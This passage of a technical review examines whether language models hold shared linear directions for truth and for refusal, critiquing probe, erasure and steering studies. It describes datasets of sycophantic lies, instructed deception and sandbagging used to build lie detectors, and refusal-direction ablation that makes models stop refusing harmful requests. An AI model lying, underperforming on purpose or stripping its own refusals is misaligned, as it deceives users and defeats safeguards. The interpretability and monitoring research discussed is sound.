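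At layer 25, a probe trained on single facts about cities transfers well to negations and conjunctions. It also handles counting over two cities, presumably because the model can check both cities without counting. Accuracy drops with three cities, but only a little further with four or five. A probe trained on the two-city task has an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city task, while one trained directly on the five-city task reaches 0.82. Some truth information is therefore linearly readable in the five-city task, but along a different direction.

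Probes fail differently on multi-step arithmetic. At layer 25, probes trained on one operation do well on one-operation problems but progressively worse on two and three. A probe trained on two operations stays below 0.65 on three, and true and false statements overlap more as operations are added, even along the direction trained to separate them. The truth direction also accounts for less of the variance as the tasks get harder, falling from 17% for plain city facts to 1.1% for five-city counting and 0.5% for three-step sums.

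These two failures support different conclusions. The counting result is evidence against a single shared direction, because the direction that works on the harder task differs from the one that works on the easier task. The arithmetic result may mean only that the model hasn't worked out whether the statement is true, so a probe has nothing to detect. Few models of this size can work out (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) while reading it. Poulis and colleagues did not measure whether the models answered the questions correctly, and they list this as future work. Vicidomini's check, which measures what share of the facts a model can produce before studying their geometry, would settle whether this explains the failure. Qwen2.5-1.5B could produce 32% of one standard set of facts, and the single truth axis did clearly worse on that set (0.792) than on facts the model could produce (0.938). The harder statements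 in Poulis and colleagues' tasks are also longer, so length is another confound.

The boundary between lookup and counting appeared in all four models. But the largest had only nine billion parameters, and none was trained to reason at length before answering, so it is unclear whether larger models build a common direction for harder statements.

### A stable plane or a passing stage

The shift from t_P to t_G could be a changing mixture within a fixed plane, or the plane itself could turn from layer to layer. If the plane is fixed, the direction of a probe trained on both polarities at layer 20 would also lie in the plane at layer 7. If it turns, the layers share only the general pattern of one component that ignores negation and one that doesn't. Measuring the fraction of variance separately at each layer cannot distinguish the two cases.

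The cosines between layers could show whether the plane turned, because a fixed plane limits how far an affirmative probe can move. At layer 7, t_P is about 1.95 times as long as t_G, so the affirmative direction makes an angle of about 63 degrees with t_G. If later layers kept the same plane and dropped t_P completely, the affirmative direction there would be t_G, and its cosine with the layer 7 affirmative direction would be about 0.46. A reliably lower value would mean that the plane had turned. This bound holds for differences in means, and only loosely for the logistic probes that Poulis and colleagues used. A cleaner test is to estimate both directions at two layers, compute the principal angles between the planes, and compare them with the angles between planes estimated from two halves of the data at the same layer. Bürger and colleagues could not have run this test because they used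 one layer, and neither later study ran it.

The available evidence suggests that "stage of processing" describes the balance between the components well, but whether the phrase also describes the plane is less clear. The balance shifts in the same order in LLaMA-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the shift is unlikely to be an artefact of one model or dataset.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong summary suspected that t_G might be a mixture of components rather than a basic feature of the model. If one component flipped sign in French text, for instance, a probe built on t_G could fail when the kind of text changed. Bürger agreed that they cannot rule this out, since nobody can test every change of text, but noted that t_G had transferred to new topics, new types of statement, real-world lies and different final punctuation. Bürger added that many more such tests would be needed.

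Training only on affirmative statements gives t_G + t_P, and the two parts can't be separated because p never varies. Similarly, training only on English statements would give the general direction plus any part that depends on the language. Each new factor that changes the sign of some component adds a dimension to the truth subspace, so what counts as t_G depends on which factors the researcher varied. Instructions seem to be another such factor. If the instructed and uninstructed directions were differences in means of equal length, a cosine near 0 between them would mean that the part that depends on the prompt is about as long as the part they share, as t_P and t_G are at layer 12.

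## Comparing truth probes across subjects and tasks

Subject matter and task can also change a truth direction, and two recent papers reach different conclusions about how much. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, conclude that truth has a separate direction for each task. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, conclude that a model has both general and specific truth directions. The studies differ in what they labelled, how they trained their probes and how they compared them, which explains much of the disagreement.

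### Predicting a model's own mistakes

Azizian and colleagues tested whether a probe can detect when a model has answered a question wrongly. Their seven datasets cover general knowledge (NQ, SimpleQA), reading comprehension (TriviaQA, SQuAD), biology (BioASQ) and mathematics (SVAMP, GSM8K). The model wrote its own answers, and a language model labelled each one by comparing it with a reference answer. The main probes were logistic classifiers on the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at the token that ends the answer.

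Probes transferred well among TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA, which all test factual recall, but poorly between most other pairs of tasks, and biology and mathematics differed from the rest. Results were similar at an earlier layer, at a different token and in two other models.

Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, but the TriviaQA and NQ pair exceeded 0.7. Cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.59 with how well one task's probe did on a second task relative to the second task's own probe, so it explained about 35% of the variation. The reported p-value of 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ is what 42 independent pairs would give, but these pairs come from only seven probes, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

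"Orthogonal" is a strong word for these cosines. A cosine of 0.4 would be far above chance for random vectors in this model's 3,584 dimensions, and it might also be near the reliability ceiling. Azizian and colleagues don't report how their cosines compare with either chance or that ceiling.

They also refitted the probes with an L1 penalty, which sets most weights to zero. Accuracy held up, and most pairs of probes shared fewer than 15% of their coordinates, while the TriviaQA and NQ probes shared more than 30%. But when several coordinates carry the same signal, this penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest, and which one it keeps depends on small changes in the data. Two sparse probes for the same task might therefore also use different coordinates. The overlap expected by chance also depends on sparsity. Two unrelated probes that each keep 10% of the coordinates would share about 10%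 of the ones they keep.

A more direct test was to rebuild each task's probe from the other six. Azizian and colleagues restricted the probe's weight vector to

θ = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + α₆θ₆

where θ₁ to θ₆ are the other tasks' probes, and fitted only the six coefficients and an offset to the target task's labels. The rebuilt probes did worse than unrestricted ones, so the six probes' span does not contain everything useful for the seventh task. However, this doesn't rule out a shared component. If every probe were the sum of a common vector and a private one, the span of six would approximately contain the common vector but not the seventh private one, and the rebuilt probe would do better than chance but worse than the original. How far it beats chance therefore matters as much as how far it falls short.

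A single probe trained on all seven datasets did about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes, and both came close to the separate probes on their own tasks. Azizian and colleagues take this as evidence that the seven probes are orthogonal, arguing that overlapping probes would interfere when added. But seven identical probes would also add up without loss, because their sum is the same probe scaled by seven. The result fits either orthogonal or identical probes, though it does show that one weight vector can detect mistakes in all seven tasks nearly as well as seven separate ones.

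Azizian and colleagues suggest that transfer fails because activations from different tasks form separate clusters. But a cluster's position cannot lower AUROC, because moving all of a task's activations by the same vector adds a constant to every score and leaves their order unchanged. The direction that separates right from wrong answers must therefore differ between clusters. Position does matter when the threshold is fixed. On unseen tasks, probes with default thresholds accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, above the target of 30%. A conservative calibration method cut this to 9%, but the probes then accepted only 24% of correct answers.

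### True statements and several kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, averaging the activations at layer 33 over the tokens of each response. Five of their datasets contain statements that are true or false by definition, as empirical fact, by logic, within a work of fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") or as ethical judgements. They also built two datasets of lies:

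- *Sycophantic lying*: the model answers a science question, then answers it again after a user with impressive credentials has stated a preferred answer. If the model switches to the user's answer, the example counts as a lie.
- *Expectation-inverted lying*: the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement breaks the instruction and counts as the lie.

Three existing datasets cover insider trading, role-played deception and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

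Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own dataset. Probes for the five kinds of truth also worked on one another's data, and the definitional probe reached 0.99 on empirical statements. Ying and colleagues chose the layer, probe type and token averaging to maximise transfer among these five datasets, so these scores are somewhat inflated. On the two datasets of lies, the same probes scored about 0.55, close to chance. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it tended to rank false statements above true ones. But a probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best individual probe.

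Probes trained on four of the truth types detected sycophantic lies better before *post-training*, the stage that turns a text predictor (the base model) into an assistant (the chat model). Their AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, against 0.62 and 0.59 in the respective chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation of sycophantic lies from the other four types may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The evidence is correlational, because no experiment changed the geometry and then measured sycophancy. In two pairs of Qwen models, the separation appeared only when the probes were much more strongly regularised. If the finding holds, post-training can make a truth subspace less shared across contexts.

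### A cosine that takes the data into account

Ying and colleagues found that the plain cosine between probes was near zero for most pairs of datasets, whether or not the probes transferred. They replaced it with the *Mahalanobis cosine*, which weights the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, and the two probes are u = (1, 3) and v = (1, −3). The plain cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so the probes point in largely opposite directions. The weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, because the first coordinate varies much more and so largely determines both probes' scores.

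The weighted cosine depends on the dataset as well as on the two directions:

| Weighting | Cosine of (1, 3) and (1, −3) |
|---|---|
| None (plain cosine) | −0.80 |
| Variances of 100 and 1 | +0.83 |
| Variances of 1 and 100 | −0.998 |

A probe's score for an activation x is uᵀx plus a constant. Over a dataset, the covariance of the scores uᵀx and vᵀx is uᵀΣv, so the weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data.

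Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), against 56% for the plain cosine. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) repeated the test on other layers, two smaller models and non-truth tasks. The weighted cosine's R² stayed above 0.93, while the plain cosine's fell as low as 0.06. For the same 70B model and layer, the plain cosine's R² was 0.44 in the repeated test, compared with 0.56 in the original.

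They also proved why the fit is so close. Let s be the gap between the average scores that a probe gives to true and false statements, divided by the standard deviation of scores within each class. With equal class sizes and normally distributed scores, AUROC = Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the reference probe, which is trained on the target data, separates the classes very well, the weighted cosine approaches

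s / √(4 + s²)

Both quantities are S-shaped functions of s, and their shapes are similar enough that plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. AUROC rises from 0.5 by about 0.56 for each unit of weighted cosine. A weighted cosine of 0.83 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.98.

The expression s/√(4 + s²) is also the correlation between a probe's scores and the true/false labels. A reference probe that separates the classes almost perfectly gives nearly the same score to every true statement and another to every false one, so its scores are nearly equivalent to the labels. The R² of 0.98 is therefore high mostly because both quantities measure how well the first probe separates the target's classes. The reference probe separates them almost perfectly partly because the samples are small. The smallest truth dataset has 371 examples, and half of them train the reference probe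 in 8,192 dimensions, where a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of so few points.

A high weighted cosine shows that two probes give similar outputs (readout transfer), but not that they lie in the same subspace. In the example, u and v agree on most inputs even though they are 143 degrees apart. Adding u to an activation raises its second coordinate and adding v lowers it, so steering along the two probes would have opposite effects if later layers depend on that coordinate.

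The choice of similarity measure also cannot explain the transfer failures that Azizian and colleagues found, because the weighted cosine tracks transfer and would be low wherever their probes failed to transfer. However, Ying and colleagues found pairs of probes with near-zero plain cosines that transferred almost perfectly, which undermines Azizian and colleagues' use of plain cosines.

Computing the weighted cosine requires labelled data from the target task, which could be used to measure transfer directly. The close fit also depends on a reference probe that accounts for covariance. With a difference-in-means direction as the reference, R² drops to 0.79.

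### Testing on tasks that the probe has not seen

*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) found that probes trained to detect *hallucination* (output that the source text does not support) on one task did not transfer to other tasks. It suggested that either the probes had fitted quirks of their datasets, in which case training on many tasks could reveal a consistent signal, or no such signal exists.

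A probe can succeed on every task in its training mixture even if the tasks don't share a truth direction. In the earlier example where truth changes only x in trivia and only y in news, a probe that scores x + y works on both, although the two truth directions are perpendicular. With thousands of dimensions and ten datasets, joint training can easily combine unrelated directions this way. Ying and colleagues tested their joint probe on new examples from datasets in its training mixture, so its success could reflect either a shared direction or such a combination. They raise the second possibility when they ask why the general directions steer poorly. A stricter test leaves a whole task out of training and evaluates the probe on that task.

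*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of truth probes across tasks, with 49 datasets grouped into 17 tasks. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained probes on 14 tasks and tested them on the other three, mainly in LLaMA2-7B-chat. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller version of this test on question-answering datasets.

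| Study | Trained on one dataset | Trained on several, tested on one left out |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (accuracy, chance 50%) | 51–54% | 69–70% |
| Cho and colleagues, five instruction-tuned models (AUROC) | 0.39–0.66 | 0.73–0.91 |
| Cho and colleagues, three GPT-2 models (AUROC) | 0.50–0.51 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Azizian and colleagues (AUROC) | poor for most pairs | well below the task's own probe |

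Results from Liu and colleagues and from Cho and colleagues suggest that some of what a probe learns from a single dataset is specific to that dataset, and that varied training data helps probes find a more general signal. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, variety mattered more than volume, and ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. The GPT-2 models are smaller and also not instruction-tuned, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference matters.

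Azizian and colleagues judged their leave-one-out result a failure because they compared it with the task's own probe. Liu and colleagues judged theirs a success because they compared it with chance and with simpler methods, such as asking the model whether an answer was correct (65%) or thresholding the answer's probability (61%). But logistic probes whose training data included the test datasets reached 79%, well above Liu and colleagues' probes. Partial sharing across tasks would produce both results.

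The 70% probe, described as a "universal hyperplane", provides little evidence of a shared subspace of the residual stream. Liu and colleagues trained it on the joined outputs of attention heads from several layers, which worked at least three percentage points better than training on the residual stream. They did not compare the hyperplane with separately estimated ones, so the result is evidence only that the readout transfers.

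Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that probes trained on simple factual statements transferred to question answering and to judging summaries. On a multiple-choice exam, these probes generally ranked answers better than probes trained on the exam itself, which is hard to explain if every task has its own truth direction. Transfer to negated statements, which failed in earlier work, improved with model capability. It succeeded on none of six topics in the weakest Llama models and on all six in the strongest, though any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success.

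Bao and colleagues' main control was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. Probes on it scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 on the trained model. This shows that the signal comes from pretraining, but it doesn't test whether tasks share a truth direction, because a model with a separate direction for every task would also pass.

### What the labels mean

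Some of the conflict arises because the labels measure different things. Ying and colleagues' five main datasets contain statements supplied by the researchers, mostly well-known facts and simple inferences, labeled by whether they are true. Azizian and colleagues instead label whether the model's own answer was right. A model that answers wrongly because it lacks the fact has no representation of the answer's falsehood for a probe to find. The probe has to rely on signs that the question is beyond the model's knowledge or ability, and these plausibly differ between a question about an obscure person and a long word problem. We would therefore expect more transfer among the factual-recall datasets than between them and mathematics, as Azizian and colleagues found.

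Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a small transformer that develops a linear truth signal by comparing the answer it has memorised with the one in the text. This mechanism could produce a signal that works across many subjects, but only for facts the model has learned.

A signal that does transfer between tasks might reflect the model's confidence in its output. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) tested for this on Mistral-7B-Instruct with ten datasets. Raw transfer scores looked reasonable, but for most pairs of datasets they were little or no better than those of a method that uses only the model's output probabilities. Neither Azizian and colleagues nor Ying and colleagues include this baseline, so we don't know how much of their successful transfer goes beyond confidence.

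Bao and colleagues connect the two kinds of label by applying a probe trained on supplied statements to answers that Llama-3.1-8B generated on TriviaQA. The answers were right 55% of the time, and keeping only those the probe accepted raised this to 64%. Based on their figures, the probe accepted about 93% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones. Statement truth and answer correctness therefore share some signal that a probe can read, but this probe missed most of the model's mistakes.

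The labels for sycophantic lying are also debatable. Ying and colleagues treat the model's first answer as its true belief and a switch as a lie. But the user in the prompt claims to be, for example, a physics professor at Stanford, which might persuade a reasonable respondent. Llama-70B switched in only 8.5% of cases, and less often when its first answer was confident or correct, which fits both updating and lying. Filtering out low-confidence first answers did not change the transfer results, but the model may still have come to represent the new answer as true. If it did, a working truth probe should score near chance on these labels.

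In the expectation-inverted lies dataset, the labels are the reverse of literal truth by design. A probe that learned literal truth from this dataset would therefore rank ordinary true and false statements backwards, and we would expect an AUROC below 0.5, such as the observed 0.28, if the probe partly learned literal truth. This result is evidence against a shared direction for honesty, but it is compatible with a shared direction for literal truth.

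### How many dimensions a series of directions shows

Ying and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection, described earlier, to look for general and specific truth directions separately. Using all the datasets together, they found five mutually orthogonal directions that each predicted truth well across datasets. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. After removing these five and some directions shared by subsets of the datasets, they trained probes on each dataset alone. Most of the resulting directions worked on their own dataset and were near chance on the others. In the main text, they report removing 14 shared directions before this last step, but the number in the appendix figures is 21 or 22.

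Finding five orthogonal directions that each predict truth does not show that truth occupies five dimensions, because several such directions can exist even when true and false statements differ on average along only one. Suppose the average difference is the vector (4, 8), and the variances within each class are 1 and 16 along the two axes. The best linear probe points along (8, 1) and has an AUROC of 0.999. After we remove that direction, the remaining one, (−1, 8), still has an AUROC of 0.91.

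This happens because the best probe does not point along the difference in means, so removing the probe's direction leaves part of that difference. If we instead removed the direction (1, 2), along which the means differ, the means would coincide and no linear probe could do better than chance. In thousands of dimensions with uneven noise, a single difference in means can produce a long series of predictive directions.

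The series does show that the truth signal is redundant, so a detector could use any of several orthogonal directions. That matters for monitoring but doesn't establish the rank of a truth subspace. Cho and colleagues similarly point out that an intervention removing one direction is enough to erase a two-class concept from linear probes, so successful erasure can't distinguish a one-dimensional mechanism from an eight-dimensional one. They instead ran distributed alignment search on a dataset of common misconceptions, using subspaces of 1 to 32 dimensions. Performance peaked between one and five dimensions in all five models, and in four of them it was lower at 32. This is better evidence of low rank, but it covers one dataset at one layer per model.

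Stacking each dataset's difference-in-means vector into a matrix and examining its singular values would measure sharing more directly. One singular value would dominate if all the datasets shared one truth direction, and all the values would be equal if their directions were orthogonal and equally long. The analysis would also need a noise estimate from separate halves of each dataset, since independent errors add spurious dimensions. Neither Ying and colleagues nor Azizian and colleagues report this analysis.

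The claim that the late directions are specific to one dataset needs its own null test. Researchers could split one dataset into random halves, treat the halves as two domains and run the whole procedure on them. Any direction that appears specific to one half must be a sampling artefact.

### Erasure as a test of sharing

If two datasets depend on the same direction, removing it should make truth unreadable in both. Ying and colleagues tested this with LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which changes activations as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from predicting the label better than guessing. They used one of the five truth types to estimate what to erase, then retrained the probes on every dataset after the erasure.

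After one truth type was erased, probes for that type fell to chance. Probes for the other types remained near-perfect on their own data, so those datasets still had usable truth directions. Before the erasure, the truth probes had transferred well to one another's datasets, but the retrained probes transferred to some datasets and failed on others. Ying and colleagues conclude that the truth types have partly overlapping sets of directions, with most directions shared by three to six datasets.

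The first part of this result is weaker evidence than it looks, because probes on one dataset can still work after another dataset's truth direction is erased, even if the two directions are nearly identical. Suppose we rescale activations so that the noise has standard deviation 1 in every direction. Suppose also that the average difference between true and false statements in dataset B has length 20 and a cosine of 0.99 with dataset A's difference, which puts the two about eight degrees apart. Erasing A's direction would leave 14% of B's difference, with a length of 2.8, which is enough for a probe on B to reach an AUROC of 0.98.

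The selective failures are also ambiguous. In this example, the probe retrained on B can use only the leftover 14%, which may reflect something peculiar to how the researchers built B. The probe could then fail on a third dataset even if all three originally had nearly the same truth direction, because transfer after erasure tests only the remaining signal, which may not resemble the main one.

A split-half control would help here too. Researchers could estimate the truth direction on half of a dataset, erase that direction and check whether probes still work on the other half. If they do, their success on a different dataset after the same erasure would be weak evidence about whether the two datasets share a truth direction. Ying and colleagues do not report this control.

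The figure of three to six datasets comes from a model that assigns a capacity to every possible subset of datasets and fits these capacities to the observed transfer scores, with a penalty on total capacity. The penalty favours sharing because it is the same for a given capacity whether one dataset uses it or six do. The model still did not assign most capacity to a direction common to all datasets, which is some evidence against complete sharing. But the capacities are fitted to AUROC values, so they are not counts of dimensions in the residual stream.

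### Steering along general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues also tested whether their directions affect a model's answers. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA Verified, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They added a truth direction at layer 15 and measured the change in log P(correct) − log P(wrong).

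Steering with directions specific to one dataset changed this difference by +0.05 on average, which raised the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction changed it by −0.07, which lowered those odds by about 7%. The effects were larger (about +0.10 and −0.11) when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer before steering, and minimal when it preferred the wrong one. Steering therefore mostly adjusted the model's confidence and did not correct its errors.

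This fits with general directions being useful for reading truth but not being what the model uses to choose answers. A simpler explanation is that the test matches some directions better than others. SimpleQA asks for facts, and many of the specific directions came from datasets of facts, while the training data for the general direction also included sycophantic lies. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. The comparison is also between 14 specific directions and a single general one, with no reported result for a random direction of the same size. That baseline is important because the effects are only a few hundredths of a log unit.

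Cho and colleagues compared a correctness direction with random directions. In Qwen2-7B, varying the strength of the correctness direction from strongly negative to strongly positive lowered the error rate on questions about misconceptions from 61% to 52%, while a random direction changed it by less than one point. They estimated and tested the direction on different questions from the same dataset, and they list causal transfer between datasets as untested.

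## Intervention tests of refusal directions and refusal cones

Refusal is easier than truth to study by intervention. Adding a truth direction to a model's activations changes its answers only slightly, which makes it hard to learn which directions the model uses. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, refusals are easy to recognize in the replies, and changing activations along a suitable direction can change the refusal rate greatly. Refusal research therefore has better evidence on causal transfer than truth research. Its evidence on geometric overlap is weaker, partly because several studies subtract activations on the same reference prompts from everything they compare.

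### One direction per model

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions at every layer and several token positions, then chose one of these vectors and tested it by intervention. Removing the activations' component along this vector sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding the vector made the models refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. They concluded that a one-dimensional subspace mediates refusal in all 13 models.

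One vector had the same effect on many requests, which is good evidence of causal transfer between them. It is weaker evidence that different requests or layers have the same direction. The vector is an average over harmful instructions on many subjects, and an average of several distinct directions can work for all of them, just as a truth probe trained on pooled datasets can work for each dataset. The vector also came from whichever layer and position worked best, so its success does not show that vectors from other layers point the same way. Finding one direction that controls refusal also does not rule out others.

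### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for those other directions. They searched for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal, and described each region as a concept cone. An n-dimensional cone has n perpendicular unit vectors b₁ to bₙ as its basis and contains every nonzero vector of the form

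r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

The perpendicular basis prevents the search from returning nearly the same direction several times. The weights must be non-negative because each basis vector strengthens refusal, and a negative weight would reverse its effect.

Wollschläger and colleagues tested refusal cones by drawing 256 random directions from each cone and intervening with each direction. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all seven models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The effect weakened as the dimension grew, because more of the sampled directions had little effect, and it weakened faster in the smaller Qwen models than in the larger ones. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that a wider residual stream (5,120 numbers in the largest Qwen model they tested, against 1,536 in the smallest) has room for more perpendicular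 directions that control refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest directions became much less effective at five dimensions, and the advantage of choosing among several directions for each prompt stopped growing at four.

The "up to five" count depends on the test and on how many weak directions one accepts. When the test was whether a direction could induce refusal, nearly all directions worked, even in the larger cones.

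### Why a cone is not a subspace

Claiming that a five-dimensional cone of directions controls refusal is much weaker than claiming that the whole five-dimensional subspace does, because the cone contains far fewer directions. A direction in the span of n basis vectors has n coordinates, each positive or negative, and the possible sign combinations divide the span into 2ⁿ regions. Reflecting one coordinate maps one region onto another, so all the regions are the same size. The cone is the region where every coordinate is positive, so it contains 1 in 2ⁿ of the span's directions, or 1 in 32 when n is five.

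For n = 5, the cone is 1 of 32 sign regions, or about 3%. The region where every sign is negative is the cone's mirror image and should have the opposite effect, since adding −r should do the opposite of adding r. The other 30 regions mix positive and negative weights, and tests inside the cone provide no evidence about them. In the truth plane of Bürger and colleagues, by contrast, every combination of the two axes has a meaning in their model.

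A refusal cone can also have more dimensions than the mechanism that produces refusal. Suppose a model's later layers compute w·x, where x is the activation and w is a fixed vector, and the model refuses when w·x is large. This model has one refusal direction, but a cone centered on w can have n orthonormal basis vectors, with w weighting them all equally. Each basis vector then has a cosine similarity of 1/√n with w, and every other direction in the cone has a higher one. Adding any of these directions therefore raises w·x and, with enough strength, induces refusal, whatever n is.

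| Dimensions of the cone | Share of the span's directions | Lowest cosine with the axis | Average cosine with the axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 0.45 | 0.84 |

In this imaginary model, the weakest directions get steadily weaker as the cone grows, while the average direction hardly changes. Wollschläger and colleagues observed a similar pattern, so finding cones that induce refusal is not strong evidence for more than one refusal direction.

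Removing a direction is a stricter test. If harmful requests differ from harmless ones only along w, removing a direction with cosine c to w removes a share c² of the difference. For a basis vector of a five-dimensional cone, that share is only a fifth. The cones that passed the removal test are therefore better evidence that several directions matter. This evidence isn't conclusive, because later layers may use a different direction from the one along which harmful and harmless requests differ. Similarly, the best direction for detecting truth can differ from the best one for steering it.

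### Perpendicular directions that affect each other

It is tempting to treat perpendicular directions as independent. Within a single layer they are. If r and v are perpendicular unit vectors, removing the part of an activation along v leaves the part along r unchanged:

r · (x − (v·x)v) = r·x − (v·x)(r·v) = r·x

Removing one direction from an activation can change the coordinate along another direction in the next layer, even when the two directions are exactly perpendicular. Suppose an activation has a coordinate of 3 along v and 1 along r, and the next layer adds half of the v coordinate to the r coordinate. The r coordinate becomes 2.5. If we remove v first, the r coordinate stays at 1.

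Wollschläger and colleagues tested the difference-in-means direction and a perpendicular direction that also controls refusal. They removed each in turn and measured how closely the activations for 128 harmful instructions aligned with the other. Removing either direction reduced alignment with the other in later layers.

This led them to a stricter criterion, *representational independence*. Two directions are representationally independent over a set of layers if removing either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer in the set. The criterion accounts for everything the intermediate layers do, including non-linear steps. However, removing a component also shortens the activation, which can change its cosine with the other direction even when its component along that direction stays the same. For example, an activation with coordinates (3, 4)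 has a cosine of 0.8 with the second axis, and removing the first coordinate raises it to 1. In a space of thousands of dimensions, any one component is usually a small part of the total length, so this distortion should be small.

Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that were approximately independent, in this sense, of the difference-in-means direction and of each other. These directions had clearly larger effects than random vectors, which served as the null baseline. The effects shrank with each further direction, either because the search gets harder as constraints accumulate or because the model has only a few independent directions. In Gemma 2 2B, intervening on several of the independent directions together had a larger effect than intervening on one. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers did not increase the effect, which suggests that those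 directions largely duplicate one another. They could be nearly parallel or act on the same later computation, and the result doesn't distinguish between the two.

Random vectors are as weak a baseline here as they are for overlap, and beating them shows only that the directions are special in some way. A more informative baseline would be a cone built around the difference-in-means direction with arbitrary perpendicular offsets and no further search. If that cone did nearly as well as the optimised one, the extra dimensions would mostly reflect how far a direction can stray from a single axis and still work.

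The search also optimised all the directions on the same targets. Wollschläger and colleagues list this as a limitation, since it may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Because the directions were selected for one particular effect, the fact that they all have it is no evidence that the model itself uses them interchangeably. Wollschläger and colleagues did show that changing a prompt's text can move activations along one of the independent directions, so at least that one can be reached without editing activations.

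### Comparisons that would test whether cones are shared

Wollschläger and colleagues did not report how much cones from different layers, random starts or models overlap. These measurements would show whether a model has a single refusal cone.

The easiest comparison would be between cones found from different random starts, since the search for independent directions varied a lot from run to run. If two runs at the same layer returned cones with little overlap, five would be a lower limit on the dimension of the region that controls refusal, and each cone would be an arbitrary piece of that region. Cones from different layers would be just as easy to compare, since layers share one coordinate system. Comparing models is harder because their coordinates are unrelated and often differ in number. A researcher would first have to fit a map between the two activation spaces, using texts that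 both models have processed.

Projector overlap, the measure used for subspaces, could compare the cones' spans. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, two random five-dimensional subspaces would have an overlap of about 0.002. But projector overlap ignores signs, which matter for cones. *Measuring dissimilarity between convex cones by means of max-min angles* (2025), a mathematics paper, describes a measure that accounts for them. For every direction in the first cone, it finds the angle to the nearest direction in the second, and it keeps the largest of these angles. It then does the same with the cones swapped. When the cones are subspaces of equal dimension, both numbers equal the largest principal angle.

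The cone between two perpendicular vectors a and b has the same span as any other two-dimensional cone in their plane, so the projector overlap between any two of these cones is 1.

| Second cone | Projector overlap | Largest angle to the nearest direction |
|---|---|---|
| Between a and b (the same cone) | 1 | 0° |
| Between a and −b | 1 | 90° |
| Between −a and −b | 1 | 135° |

This measure records the worst case, so one badly estimated basis vector would dominate it. Researchers would need to measure the angle between repeated runs at the same layer as a baseline before they could interpret a large angle between layers.

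### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. A request may be incomplete, need abilities the model lacks, or treat the model as a person. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, collected 11 such categories from four datasets. For each category, they computed a difference in means between 32 prompts the model should decline and 32 ordinary ones.

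In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between the 11 directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Joad and colleagues describe the typical value as 0.4–0.6, and the median of the 55 pairs in their matrix is 0.57. The directions form two groups, with seven concerning safety and content policy and four concerning requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. The average cosine in the matrix is 0.71 within the safety group, 0.64 within the other group, and 0.42 between the groups.

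Estimation noise can't explain these differences. When Joad and colleagues repeatedly estimated a category's direction from different samples of 32 prompts, the estimates had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99 with each other. Overlap between samples somewhat inflates these cosines for the smallest categories. The hate-speech pool, for example, had only 47 usable prompts, so any two samples of 32 share at least 17. But the cosines were just as high for categories with 128 prompts.

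It is less clear what the cosines would be if nothing were shared. Ten of the 11 directions are computed by subtracting prompts from the same pool of ordinary requests. Suppose that two refusal categories and the ordinary requests sit at three unrelated points in activation space, equally far from one another. These points form an equilateral triangle, so the directions from the ordinary requests to the two categories meet at 60 degrees. Their cosine is 0.5, even though the categories have nothing in common except that they differ from ordinary requests.

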